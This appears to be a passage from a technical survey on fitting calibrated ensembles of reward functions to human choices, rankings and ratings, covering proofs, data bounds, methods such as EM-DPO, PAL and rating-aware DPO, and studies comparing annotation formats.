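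The compromise of matching joint ratings for only two responses at a time is also NP-hard, even with two grades. The proof follows the one for pairwise comparisons but replaces the ordering problem with maximum cut, the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The number of links between the groups is a linear function of the shares of people who give two responses different grades, so a fast test of those shares would give a fast way to find the largest cut.

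### Pruning outliers

The pairwise limit on outliers relies on the disagreement score Φ. For a question with L answers, let Φ be the chance that a random annotator gives a different answer from the reward function. This equals the total variation distance between the function's single answer and the distribution of the population's answers, so total variation can replace the absolute differences in the pairwise proof.

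The rest of the argument, including the use of Markov's inequality, carries over. Let T be the average total variation between the ensemble and the population. For any β of at least 2, the functions with

Φ > β × (lowest achievable Φ) + (β + 1)T

have at most 1/(β − 1) of the weight. Removing them in the same way as for pairs leaves an average total variation of at most T + 1/(β − 1).

Developers can use the squared error ε to bound T, which is at most ½√(Lε). For pairs, this gives the same allowance as the original theorem. With an error of 0.02, T is at most 0.14 for a slate of four and 0.35 for rankings of four. For rankings, the allowance alone is then more than 1 at β = 2, which no disagreement score can exceed.

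Even with a perfect ensemble, the guarantee is often vacuous. The lowest achievable Φ is at least one minus the average share of the most popular answer. If that average share is half or less, the threshold is at least 1 and no function can exceed it. The most popular answer always has at least half the population when there are two options, but often has less when there are three or more. Among the ten annotators, for example, the most popular first choice has only 40 percent. With full rankings, almost every function disagrees with almost everyone, and the score barely distinguishes a ranking that nearly matches an annotator's from one that completely reverses it.

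Measuring how far apart two answers are, instead of only whether they differ, solves this problem. The proof works for any distance between answers that obeys the triangle inequality, as long as T becomes the average distance that people's answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For rankings, a natural distance is the fraction of pairs that two people order differently, which restores the original disagreement score and its guarantee. For ratings, the distance can be the gap between two grades divided by the length of the scale. T is then the average difference in cumulative shares, which is at most √ε, where ε is the average squared error in those shares. So ratings keep the original allowance of (β + 1)√ε, however many grades the scale has.

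### How much data does a longer slate take?

For pairwise comparisons, the amount of data an ensemble needs depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible the reward functions' comparisons are. Longer slates need no new measure of flexibility, because the way a function orders every pair in a slate determines both its top option and its full ranking.

N slates of ℓ responses contain Nℓ(ℓ − 1)/2 pairs. Sauer's lemma, which limits the number of patterns in terms of d, says that one reward function can produce at most

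(eNℓ(ℓ − 1)/(2d))^d

patterns on them. The bound depends on the logarithm of this number, so slate size has only a modest effect. Take d = 4,096 and as many questions as the largest dataset of Halpern and colleagues, 263,256. Compared with pairs, the logarithm is 35 percent larger for slates of four and 74 percent larger for slates of ten.

The weights add little to this. Once the members' answers are fixed, the squared error on each question is a quadratic function of the k weights, whether the question has two possible answers or 3.6 million. A classical theorem by Warren limits how many patterns such functions can produce. These steps replace the d′ of the pairwise bound with a number that grows in proportion to kd log(kdℓ). The largest possible squared error is now 2 instead of 1, which doubles the bound. Like the original, the new bound is far too loose to estimate how much data a real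 ensemble needs, but it suggests that longer slates don't require vastly more questions.

Ratings are different because the comparisons a class of reward functions can produce don't determine how flexible its grades are. Suppose all the functions in a class order the responses to each prompt in the same way, but can add any constant to the scores for a prompt. The class produces only one pattern of comparisons, so d is zero. Yet with one rated response per prompt, it could fit any set of grades perfectly, even pure noise.

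For ratings, the relevant quantity is the largest number of cases for which the functions can land above or below a set of cut-offs in every possible pattern. If developers train only a linear output layer on a fixed representation, this quantity is at most the size of the representation, plus one if the layer adds a constant. The rest of the argument is the same with this quantity in place of d, and the guarantee depends only logarithmically on the number of grades.

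### One answer or two?

With n independent annotators per question, the pairwise lemma on measured error becomes

expected measured error = true error + average of (1 − sum of q_a²)/n

As with pairs, a single answer per question is therefore enough to compare ensembles. If the annotator gives answer a, the measured error is

1 − 2q̂_a + sum of all q̂_b²

Single answers don't always determine the true error. For example, an ensemble that splits evenly on every pair has a measured error of 0.5 whatever the annotators answer. Its true error is zero if people are evenly divided on each pair and 0.5 if they are unanimous.

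Two independent answers to each question can. The missing quantity, the sum of q_a², is the chance that two random people give the same answer. If they give answers a and a′, an estimate that is correct on average is

sum of all q̂_b² − q̂_a − q̂_a′ + (1 if the answers are the same, 0 if not)

For the evenly split ensemble, this averages zero when people are divided and 0.5 when they are unanimous. For the ensemble of eight rankings, it averages 1/8 − 1/24 − 1/24 + 1/24, which equals the correct value of 0.083. With only one ranking per question, the same ensemble would have a measured error of 1.04, nearly all of it noise.

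The estimate for a single question can be negative, so it is useful only as an average over many questions. The two answers must also come from different people, because someone who answers twice tends to agree with themselves, which would make the population look more united than it is. For ratings, the method works on each cumulative share.

Total variation can't be estimated without bias from n answers per question. The average of any estimate based on n answers is a polynomial in the population's shares, but total variation contains absolute values, which no polynomial can reproduce. Developers with few answers per question can instead estimate the squared error and use it to bound total variation.

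### The guarantees side by side

The table compares the formats for one prompt with m responses, using β = 2 for outliers and a five-point rating scale. For ratings, ε is the average squared error in the cumulative shares.

| Format | Functions enough for an error of ε | Limit for an exact match, m = 4 | Finding an exact match | Outlier guarantee | What the amount of data depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
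| Pairs | 1/(2ε) | 7 | NP-hard | Holds, but weak when people are divided | Flexibility of comparisons, d |
| First choices from the full slate | (1 − 1/m)/ε | 4 | Immediate | Empty unless the favourite averages over half | d and the logarithm of slate size |
| Choices from every slate | Fewer than 1/ε | 18 | Linear in a table that grows exponentially; NP-hard in general if slates are missing | Often empty, as for first choices | d and the logarithm of slate size |
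| Full rankings | Fewer than 1/ε, but a small ε can hide large errors | 24 | Immediate from observed rankings | Same as for pairs, if measured by pairwise disagreement | d and the logarithm of slate size |
| Separate ratings | 1/(4ε) | 17 | Immediate | Holds, if measured by the gap between grades | Flexibility of grades, not of comparisons |

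## How can existing ensemble methods be trained on choices, rankings and ratings?

The simplest way is to convert every answer into pairwise comparisons, which existing training methods accept. Developers can instead change the part of a method that predicts an annotator's answer. This change is often small for choices and rankings, but ratings take more work.

### Converting everything to pairs

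A ranking of K responses can be split into K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is six for four responses and 45 for ten. Statisticians call this rank breaking. If every annotator ranks all the responses, the fraction of rankings that put A above B is exactly the share of annotators who prefer A to B, so rank breaking gives correct soft labels for pairwise calibration. But it discards the record of which comparisons came from the same ranking, so it also loses the share of annotators who ranked each response first.

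Comparisons from the same ranking also depend on each other, since someone who ranks A above C and C above B must rank A above B. Software that treats them as independent will report too much certainty. Suppose every order of K responses is equally common. Each response's number of wins in a ranking is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to K − 1, which has a variance of (K² − 1)/12. If its K − 1 comparisons were independent coin flips, the variance would be (K − 1)/4. The true variance is (K + 1)/3 times as large, so the six comparisons from a ranking of four carry only as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the 45 from a ranking of ten carry as much as about 12.

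Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied how much precision is lost by splitting rankings into pairs when one linear reward function generates the rankings through the Plackett–Luce model. Both the pairwise fit and the fit to whole rankings converge on the correct scores, but whole rankings give more precise estimates in large samples. The difference can be small. If all the scores are equal, a standard variance calculation shows that the pairwise fit needs about 4 percent more rankings for the same precision with three responses per ranking, 6 percent more with four and 15 percent more with ten.

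Plackett–Luce can also make rankings look more informative than they are. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that a ranking of K items can contain K/2 copies of the same pair, A and B, and that the model treats each copy as an independent vote. The paper warns that this may be an artefact, because a person is unlikely to rank the copies independently. An annotator with a fixed ranking would put A above B every time, so the extra copies would add no information.

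Dependence between pairs doesn't bias the stagewise training method of Halpern and colleagues, because its squared error is a sum over pairs, but it does reduce the effective amount of data. PersonalLLM, the largest dataset in their experiments, has 263,256 pairs for 9,402 training prompts. That is 28 per prompt, the number of pairs among eight responses, so the dataset appears to consist of slates of eight responses, with ten reward models each scoring all eight. If so, the bound on measured error, which assumes independent pairs, should use a sample size of at most 9,402, the number of slates. The scores would also show which of the eight responses each reward model rated highest, so developers could test first-choice calibration without collecting new data.

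### When the conversion gives wrong shares

Best-of-slate choices convert less well. If someone picks A from A, B and C, the usual conversion records that A beat B and that A beat C. People who pick C contribute nothing to the comparison of A with B, so A's recorded share against B is

first choices for A / (first choices for A + first choices for B)

Another shortcut is to keep only the comparisons between adjacent options in a full ranking. The table shows both shortcuts applied to the ten annotators from the running example.

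| Pair | True pairwise share | Share from first choices | Share from neighbours in the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 40% | 57% | 0% |
| A over C | 40% | 57% | 57% |
| B over C | 30% | 50% | 30% |

More annotators wouldn't reduce these errors. The first-choice conversion is accurate under the Plackett–Luce model, in which the odds of picking A over B don't depend on the other options on the slate. When people disagree in a structured way, as these ten do, that assumption fails, and the conversion introduces errors into the soft labels before training starts.

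Converting ratings or scores into votes on which of two responses is better loses different information. The votes don't show how large the gap was or whether the responses were good or bad. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, but Halpern and colleagues converted only the helpfulness ratings into votes. For PersonalLLM, each reward model's vote went to the response it scored higher.

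They also don't say how they treated equal ratings in HelpSteer2, although dropping ties and splitting them can produce quite different soft labels.

### A stagewise method for slates

Halpern and colleagues' method adds one reward model at a time, training each to correct the ensemble's remaining error. It can be adapted to slates and ratings, but there appear to be no published tests of such adaptations, so the versions below are proposals.

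For a slate, replace the logistic function with a softmax, which turns a reward function's scores into probabilities that add up to one:

s_a = exp(r(a)/T) / sum over the slate of exp(r(b)/T)

As T approaches zero, s becomes a firm vote for the highest-scoring response. Let q be the list of first-choice shares and q̂ the ensemble's current votes. The residual, q − q̂, is now a list with one entry per response, and its entries add up to zero. As with pairs, a new function with weight α has the target

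q̂ + (q − q̂)/α

The error left after adding the function s equals α² times the squared distance between s and this target, so training s to approach the target reduces the ensemble's error.

The ten annotators' first-choice shares are 0.4 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.3 for C. The best function to start with picks A, giving a squared error of 0.54. Adding one that picks B, with the best weights, reduces the error to 0.135, and adding one that picks C reduces it to zero. The pairwise version reached an error of 0.002 with two functions, neither of which put B first, whereas training on first choices can't finish until some function does.

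A trained function can score two responses almost equally, so that a tiny difference decides its vote. For example, after the first step, with α at 0.5, the target is −0.2 for A and 0.6 for each of B and C, and the closest softmax splits evenly between B and C. Over thousands of prompts, votes decided this way might not add up to a coherent viewpoint. Lowering T discourages near-ties, but it also makes training harder, because a function that scores the wrong response far above the others gets almost no signal about how to improve.

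Counting the softmax probabilities themselves as votes would avoid the mismatch between training and voting, but a single function could then match all the first-choice shares by itself. That would be the Plackett–Luce model again, which gets the pairwise shares wrong.

A better remedy is to train on pairs and slates together by adding their squared errors. With three responses, the pair shares and slate shares together determine the share of every ranking, so an ensemble of firm voters that matches both must contain the annotators' rankings in the right proportions.

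A full ranking of four responses supplies everything this combined loss needs, because it shows what the person would pick from each of the six pairs, four triples and one slate of four. Developers can apply the softmax loss to all eleven slates instead of training on the shares of all 24 possible rankings, most of which would be zero in a small sample. The loss still can't distinguish between mixes of rankings that lead to the same choices from every slate.

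If the same annotators rank every slate, a more direct method is to pick k of them and train one reward function on each person's rankings. Picking at random keeps the average error low but may represent particular groups poorly. In their work on ranking compression, Halpern and colleagues give an example where developers must pick two of four rankings of six responses. Every two of the rankings share a feature that the other two lack, such as placing a certain response in the top three. Half the population has each feature, so proportional representation requires at least one chosen ranking to have it. No choice of two rankings achieves this for every feature, because the two left out always share one that neither chosen ranking has. Newly constructed rankings can satisfy representation rules that no selection from the annotators' own rankings can.

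### A stagewise method for ratings

For ratings, each reward function also needs cut-off points between grades, t₁ < t₂ < t₃ < t₄ on a five-point scale. Training can keep them in order by learning the gaps between them as exponentials, which are always positive. The function's smoothed vote that a response deserves grade g or lower is

σ((t_g − r)/T)

The residuals are the differences between the population's cumulative shares and the ensemble's. The target for a new function has the same form as before, with one entry per cut-off.

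Suppose half the annotators rate a response 4 and half rate it 2. The first function may predict 3, which nobody gave, because its error is as low as that of 2 or 4. Later functions can predict 2 and 4, and if developers choose all the weights again after each step, the first function's weight can fall to zero, so training it would have been wasted in this single-response example.

Fitting each response's ratings separately doesn't determine what share of people prefer one response to another. If the same people rated both responses, developers can convert those ratings into comparisons and add the pairwise error to the loss. Even then, the ensemble may use some of its reward functions to reproduce how strictly or generously people grade.

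### EM-DPO: learning types of people

EM-DPO, a method from Chidambaram and colleagues, can already be trained on choices among more than two options. It combines direct preference optimisation with expectation–maximisation, a standard way to fit models with hidden groups. It assumes that the population contains K types of people, that each person's type is unknown, and that a person's type doesn't affect which prompts they see.

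The method trains one language model per type. If π_k is the model for type k and π₀ the model before tuning, the score of a response y is β log(π_k(y)/π₀(y)). The probability that someone of type k picks a response is a softmax of these scores over the slate. Training then repeats two steps:

1. **Estimate each person's type.** Multiply the type's current share of the population by the probabilities it assigns to the person's answers. Dividing by the total over all types gives γ, the probability that the person belongs to that type.
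2. **Update the types.** Set each type's share to the average γ, and train its language model on everyone's answers, weighting each person by their γ for that type.

Suppose two types are equally common, and someone's first answer has a probability of 0.8 under one and 0.3 under the other. The person belongs to the first type with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 percent. A second answer with the same probabilities raises this to 88 percent. Someone whose type is unclear contributes to several models, because the method never has to assign anyone to a single type.

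EM-DPO maximises the likelihood of people's answers rather than minimising calibration error, but the two aims are related. If each person gives one answer, the likelihood depends only on the mixture's predicted first-choice shares, and it is highest when these match the observed shares. With several answers per person, the method also fits which answers tend to come from the same person. Unlike Halpern and colleagues' reward functions, EM-DPO's types choose between options probabilistically, so they can represent people who don't always make the same choice.

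To train on full rankings, developers only need to multiply the softmax by the remaining Plackett–Luce factors. Ratings are harder to use because direct preference optimisation determines a response's reward only up to a constant that depends on the prompt. The constant cancels when someone compares responses to the same prompt, but an absolute grade depends on it. Developers would have to learn the constant for every prompt, train an explicit reward model, or use only the gaps between ratings.

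### Turning the types into one model

Chidambaram and colleagues also combine the types into a single model by minimising the largest regret. A type's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best model, minus what it gets from the combined one. In the lightweight version of their algorithm, training starts with equal weights on the types and repeatedly:

1. trains the combined model for a few batches, counting each person according to the weights of the types they probably belong to;
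2. calculates every type's regret;
3. multiplies each type's weight by the exponential of its regret times a learning rate, so that badly served types count for more in the next round.

As a fairness rule, regret has an advantage over maximising the reward of the worst-off type. The latter depends on the overall level of each type's rewards, which can't be inferred from comparisons. Regret doesn't depend on this level, because adding a constant to all of a type's rewards raises its best possible reward and its actual reward equally. But regret still depends on the scale of each type's rewards and on the best reward a model could achieve for that type.

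Minimising the largest regret is different from calibration. Suppose 90 percent of people want one answer, 10 percent want another, and both groups lose equally from getting the wrong one. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the original model, the largest regret is smallest when the ensemble serves each answer half the time, whereas a calibrated ensemble would serve them 90 and 10 percent of the time.

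### Do choices among three work better in practice?

Chidambaram and colleagues compared slates of two and three using MPI, a set of 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities. The first two, with 30 percent of users each, had exactly opposite tastes, so pairwise choices couldn't identify them. The other 40 percent of users had the third personality. Each user made one choice, either between two phrases or among three, and the researchers tuned Mistral 7B on these choices.

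For each personality, they reported the accuracy of whichever model in the ensemble suited it best.

| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Simple clustering, choices between two | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| Simple clustering, choices among three | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
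| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Separate models trained with the true personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Larger slates made EM-DPO more accurate for the two opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but slightly less accurate for the third. Its reward margin, the average score gap between the chosen and rejected phrases, also rose with larger slates for all three personalities, from 0.116 to 0.152, 0.134 to 0.423 and 0.585 to 0.729. The single model was more accurate than three-option EM-DPO for the third personality, and simple clustering had a larger margin for the first, although Chidambaram and colleagues write that three-option EM-DPO performs best on both measures.

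The improvement is also small compared with the remaining gap to models trained on the true personalities. The results table has no error bars, and choosing the best model for each personality inflates the scores. The researchers found that four models per ensemble worked best. On the 256 evaluation examples listed in the settings, the best of four models guessing at random would average about 53 percent. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in a choice among three options.

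A second experiment simulated 1,500 users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 32 questions each. The researchers turned each multiple-choice answer into a pair by randomly marking one of the other options as rejected, so this experiment didn't test slates of more than two options. EM-DPO's accuracy ranged from 71.0 to 76.7 percent by country. A single model for everyone ranged from 68.1 to 75.4 percent, but was more accurate than EM-DPO for Indonesia and Mexico.

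The regret results are stronger. On the polls, the combined model's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary direct preference optimisation and 3.54 for sampling the ensemble's models equally. On the personality data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26. However, these regrets were calculated from the rewards that EM-DPO inferred for its four types, so they may not reflect the regrets of the simulated groups.

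### Replacing the pairwise part of other methods

MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, also fits several reward models. According to Chidambaram and colleagues, it assigns each person to a single cluster and then tunes a language model to maximise the lowest reward among the clusters. The method uses the Bradley–Terry model both to measure how well a cluster fits someone's answers and to train the cluster's reward model on them. To use choices and rankings, it is enough to replace Bradley–Terry in both places with a softmax over the slate for choices and the full Plackett–Luce formula for rankings.

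The final step compares reward levels between clusters without using a likelihood. Choices and rankings don't determine those levels, so the new likelihood doesn't make the lowest reward meaningful. Ratings could make it meaningful if everyone used the scale in the same way.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a reward function built from a small set of shared prototypes. In one version, the model places responses in a learned space and scores them higher the closer they are to the user's ideal point, which is a weighted average of the prototypes. Once the model has learned the space and prototypes, it only has to learn one weight per prototype for each new user.

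The only part of PAL that depends on pairs is its loss, which uses the difference between two responses' scores. A softmax of the scores would let PAL learn from larger slates, and adding cut-off points for each user would let it learn from ratings. The result wouldn't automatically be a small calibrated ensemble. PAL's training data must identify who gave each answer, and its prototypes are combined to form users' reward functions rather than serving as voters themselves. If half the users are at one prototype and half are midway between two, giving the prototypes votes in proportion to their average weights could misrepresent the second half. Developers could instead count every user's own reward function as a voter, then select or sample a smaller set.

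In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, PAL correctly predicted 92.8 percent of choices by users in the training data. For new users, it predicted 91.6 percent after seeing ten choices from each. A personalised version of direct preference optimisation scored about 91 percent for users in the training data but only 55 percent for new users. The preferences were artificial, with the majority always preferring the longer summary and the minority the shorter one. The test therefore shows that PAL can detect a simple split from few answers, but real disagreements are more complicated.

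*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a similar method, low-rank reward modelling, which learns a few basic reward functions and models each annotator's reward function as a weighted combination of them. It also requires annotator identities and maximises a Bradley–Terry likelihood, which can be replaced in the same way to train on slates and rankings.

Distributional preference learning needs a bigger change to be trained on choices, rankings and ratings. This method, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one score. An and Du report that it can detect when hidden differences between people affect comparisons, and that using this information can make a model less vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

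In the method's standard form, the chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds an independent draw from B's. The obvious extension to a slate is to make the chance that A is chosen the chance that its draw is the highest, but the independence assumption then causes errors. In the polarised population, half the people rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. A model in which A and C each score +1 or −1 with equal probability, and B always scores 0, matches every pairwise share if ties count as half a vote for each side. But it predicts that 25 percent of people like B best, when nobody does, because A and C both score −1 a quarter of the time.

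To fix this, the method would need to draw all of a person's scores together, as an ensemble does when it picks one reward function for the whole slate. A new likelihood can't solve the problem while the draws remain independent. The original design already suits separate ratings, because a distribution over scores can represent a distribution over grades once cut-off points are added.

### Adding ratings to direct preference optimisation

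Other researchers use ratings to train one model better, without trying to represent disagreement. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, start with pairs for which the data include both the preferred response and a rating gap, g. Let d be the tuned model's score for the preferred response minus its score for the other one. Ordinary direct preference optimisation minimises −log σ(d). They propose two main alternatives:

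- **RDPO:** −log σ(d − (β/β₁)g)
- **ML-RDPO:** −log σ(d) + (g − d)²/(2V)

In RDPO, a larger rating gap requires the model to favour the preferred response more strongly, and a smaller β₁ gives the ratings more weight. ML-RDPO directly pulls the model's score gap towards the rating gap, more strongly when V is small. It can also use data in which some pairs have no ratings, because its ranking and rating terms are separate.

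The guarantee for RDPO measures rating quality by the average squared difference between the rating gap and the true reward gap. Call this E_rating, and let E_DPO be the corresponding error term for ordinary direct preference optimisation. With the right β₁, the shortfall from the best possible model is at most proportional to

√(C × min(E_DPO, E_rating))

where C measures how poorly the training responses cover those that a tuned model might write. Good ratings therefore improve the bound, and bad ones don't make it worse. But the right β₁ depends on E_rating, which developers don't usually know, so they have to tune it by experiment.

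ML-RDPO makes the stronger assumption that rating gaps follow a normal distribution centred on the true reward gap, with variance V. Its bound then grows only polynomially with the largest possible reward, whereas the bounds for methods that use only comparisons grow exponentially. This is because large reward gaps make choices almost unanimous. Under Bradley–Terry, a gap of 5 gives the better response 99.3 percent of the votes and a gap of 6 gives it 99.8 percent, so telling the two gaps apart takes many comparisons. An accurate rating gap would show the difference immediately. Gaps between grades on a five-point scale can't be exactly normal, though, because they take only nine values.

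Viano and colleagues tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset with ratings from an AI judge. They tested each model on two benchmarks, where another AI system compared its answers with GPT-4's. RDPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and ML-RDPO in two. When the researchers swapped the ratings of the two responses in up to 30 percent of the training pairs, RDPO's performance fell quickly with β₁ at 1/40 but barely changed at 1/10. ML-RDPO still did better than ordinary direct preference optimisation when only half the pairs had ratings.

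None of this tests whether the method can represent a divided population, because the theory assumes one true reward for each response. In the earlier example, 60 percent of people slightly prefer A and 40 percent strongly prefer B. The comparison term in ML-RDPO favours A, while the rating term favours B, which has the higher average rating. With V at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the rating term dominates and the model favours B. This accounts for how strongly people feel, but the trained model still has a single set of preferences for the whole population.

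Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use labels such as "slightly better" to set the margin by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's. They also learn how much weight to give departures from that margin for each prompt. On 400 HelpSteer3 prompts, a version that also adjusts for length beat ordinary direct preference optimisation 68 percent of the time, counting ties as half, with a reward model as the judge. They note that their losses don't give the probability of each strength label, which would require boundaries between the labels and a way to account for ties. A low loss therefore wouldn't show that a model matches the share of people who say "slightly better", even if developers trained several such models.

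ML-RDPO is easier to turn into a plural method because its loss comes from the probability of both the comparison and the rating gap. Developers could use that probability in EM-DPO's first step to estimate each person's type, then train each type's model with the weighted ML-RDPO loss. Using rating gaps would avoid the unknown constant for each prompt. But if two people agree on everything and one uses a wider range of ratings, this method might assign them to different types. To prevent this, developers would need to estimate how each person uses the rating scale along with their type. No published experiment appears to have combined ML-RDPO with EM-DPO in this way.

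## Which format should be collected on a fixed budget?

Developers who want to know how opinions are distributed will probably learn most by asking people to rank short lists of responses. Reading the responses takes much of the effort of judging them, and someone who has read three can probably rank them in little more time than it takes to pick the best. Ratings are worth adding if developers also need to know how good the responses are. This advice is based partly on arithmetic, because most studies that compare formats test how well each one recovers a single correct order rather than the spread of opinion.

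### Do ratings and comparisons agree?

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had crowdworkers judge 500 pairs of responses in two ways. Some workers picked the better response or called the two equal. Others rated each response by itself from 1 to 7, and the researchers compared the ratings to see which response scored higher. The two methods gave the same result for only 40.6 percent of pairs.

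The two methods picked opposite winners in 14 percent of pairs. In another 45 percent, the mismatch was milder, with one method producing a tie and the other a winner. They agreed on the remaining 41 percent or so, but two unrelated sets of answers would have matched about 33 percent of the time, given how often each method produced ties and winners.

Thirteen annotators gave the ratings and thirteen gave the comparisons, apparently with no overlap, so the figure mixes the effect of the format with ordinary disagreement between people. It doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves that often. Even on the same comparisons, one worker's answers agreed with the majority of three others only 63 percent of the time, counting a tie against a winner as half an agreement. The researchers also asked one AI model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, for both ratings and comparisons, and its answers matched on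 42 percent of 42,000 pairs. Format alone can therefore change an AI model's answers, but this experiment can't separate the effect of format from other causes of disagreement in people.

The evaluation format also affected which AI system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 drafts. When people compared the results with a reference model's responses, the comparison-trained system improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained system and 5 for the rating-trained one. An ensemble that matches people's answers in one format could therefore look badly calibrated when developers test it in another.

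### What happens when the same people use both formats?

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings and pairwise comparisons from the same people on the same items. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They rated every painting from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique, and compared 612 pairs per category on each quality.

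The experts agreed with each other more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. Each expert compared a painting with about 24 others but rated it only once per quality, so the extra data could explain some of the gap. But the researchers report that comparisons still produced more agreement when they equalised the number of judgements.

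A strict grader and a generous one can put the paintings in the same order, so differences in strictness alone don't explain the lower agreement. But with only five grades, many of the 50 paintings must tie, and an expert's standards may drift during a long session. Higher agreement is useful if the goal is a single ranking. A developer studying disagreement would also want to know how much of it is noise, which would require the same experts to judge the paintings more than once.

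### Are comparisons faster?

Comparisons are sometimes the better choice, depending on which format they replace. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to compare or score AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks. An AI model had been prompted to write the answers at three levels of quality, so the intended order was known. Comparisons took less than half as long as scores. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 67 percent of the time, against 54 percent for scores. Averaging about 50 judgements of each kind per task widened the gap, giving a mean rank correlation with the intended order of 0.91 for comparisons and 0.15 for scores.

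However, these lawyers scored each answer against a detailed list of criteria, which is slower than choosing a grade from 1 to 5. In a much smaller test of simple ratings, *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) had eight people judge how well captions described images. Ratings took about ten seconds each, and comparisons weren't significantly faster.

Developers who keep only the average rating lose information about how people's ratings differed. For example, the same eight people gave two captions an average of 2.4 out of 5 each. One caption's ratings were all between 1 and 3, while the other got a 1 or 2 from six people and a 5 from two.

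Comparisons can be unreliable too. According to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), even qualified annotators struggled to stay consistent when they compared complex, high-quality responses. Some of their preferences were circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. The ranking format doesn't allow circular preferences, but the person who fills in a ranking may be just as unsure.

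### Buying ratings first and comparisons later

Several researchers have tried to combine the strengths of the two formats. In *The Benefits of Diversity*, Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026) treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item on the borderline between favourable and unfavourable, which puts ratings and comparisons on one scale. Their model estimates from the data where that borderline lies. In their simulations, they used cheap ratings to get a rough score for each of 100 items, then spent the rest of the budget on comparisons, mostly between items that had scored well.

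A mixture of ratings and comparisons was more accurate than either format alone when comparisons cost three or eight times as much as ratings and the measure of accuracy gave much more weight to the top items. In one test, mixing raised the correlation with the true scores from about 0.6 to over 0.9, and the split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget. That budget would have paid for 1,000 ratings of every item, far more than most developers could afford. Mixing brought no benefit when all items counted equally, the two formats cost the same and the pairs were random.

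Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, work with much smaller budgets and choose every question in light of the answers so far. Their aim is to find the best k items, such as job applicants or AI systems, using thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and pairwise comparisons. The algorithm keeps an estimate of each item's quality, θ, and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. In its simplest form, it then sets a cut-off, q, that k items should exceed on average, and calculates

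expected loss = sum over the current top k of E[max(q − θ, 0)] + sum over the rest of E[max(θ − q, 0)]

E is the average over the possible values of θ. The first sum measures how far the chosen items might fall short of the cut-off, and the second measures how far the rejected items might exceed it. The algorithm picks the question expected to reduce this loss most per unit of cost, so it concentrates on uncertain items near the cut-off. When the budget is nearly spent, it switches to questions that could improve the selection immediately.

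In their final version, Goldberger and Rudi replaced the fixed cut-off with one that moves with the items' quality. With a fixed cut-off, ratings showing that all the items are better or worse than expected reduce the calculated loss, even though they don't help anyone choose between the items.

The simulations assumed that ratings are right 75 percent of the time and comparisons 85 percent, and that the budget would buy four ratings per item. In the illustrated example, the adaptive method asked mostly for ratings in the first half of the budget, then gradually moved to comparisons between items near the cut-off. Using ratings alone produced losses 1.3 to 16 times as large as the adaptive method's. Using comparisons alone did about as well as the adaptive method when comparisons cost twice as much as ratings. When they cost three times as much, losses rose by 57 to 167 percent for comparisons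 alone, but by only 43 to 88 percent for the adaptive method. The adaptive method also beat a simple rule of half ratings, then half comparisons, in 22 of 24 set-ups, by up to 29 percent.

The painting study by Zhao and colleagues instead uses comparisons to order the paintings and ratings to place that order on a 1-to-5 scale. The researchers use paintings with closely matching expert ratings as anchors, pulling each anchor's score towards its average rating while fitting the comparisons. With anchors, the scores from two fitting methods differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without them.

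### Does this advice apply to people who disagree?

All three methods aim at one common ordering and treat differences between people as noise, so their results may not apply to a divided population. Suppose 30 percent of people rank a response first and everyone else dislikes it. Most of its ratings are thumbs-down, so Goldberger and Rudi's method would soon treat it as a weak candidate and switch to questions about other responses. Developers who want to represent that minority would need to keep asking about it. They might also want to know whether people like all the responses or none of them, which the moving cut-off is designed to ignore.

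Goldberger and Rudi simulated raters who differed in strictness or accuracy, and their method worked fairly well, but they didn't simulate raters who want different things. In the painting study, the anchors are by design the items experts disagree about least, and the final scores don't show who disagreed.

An adaptive method for measuring shares would need a different target. Let p be the true share on a question and n the number of annotators who answer it. The variance of the observed share is p(1 − p)/n. For a fixed total number of answers, the sum of these variances is smallest when

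n is proportional to √(p(1 − p))

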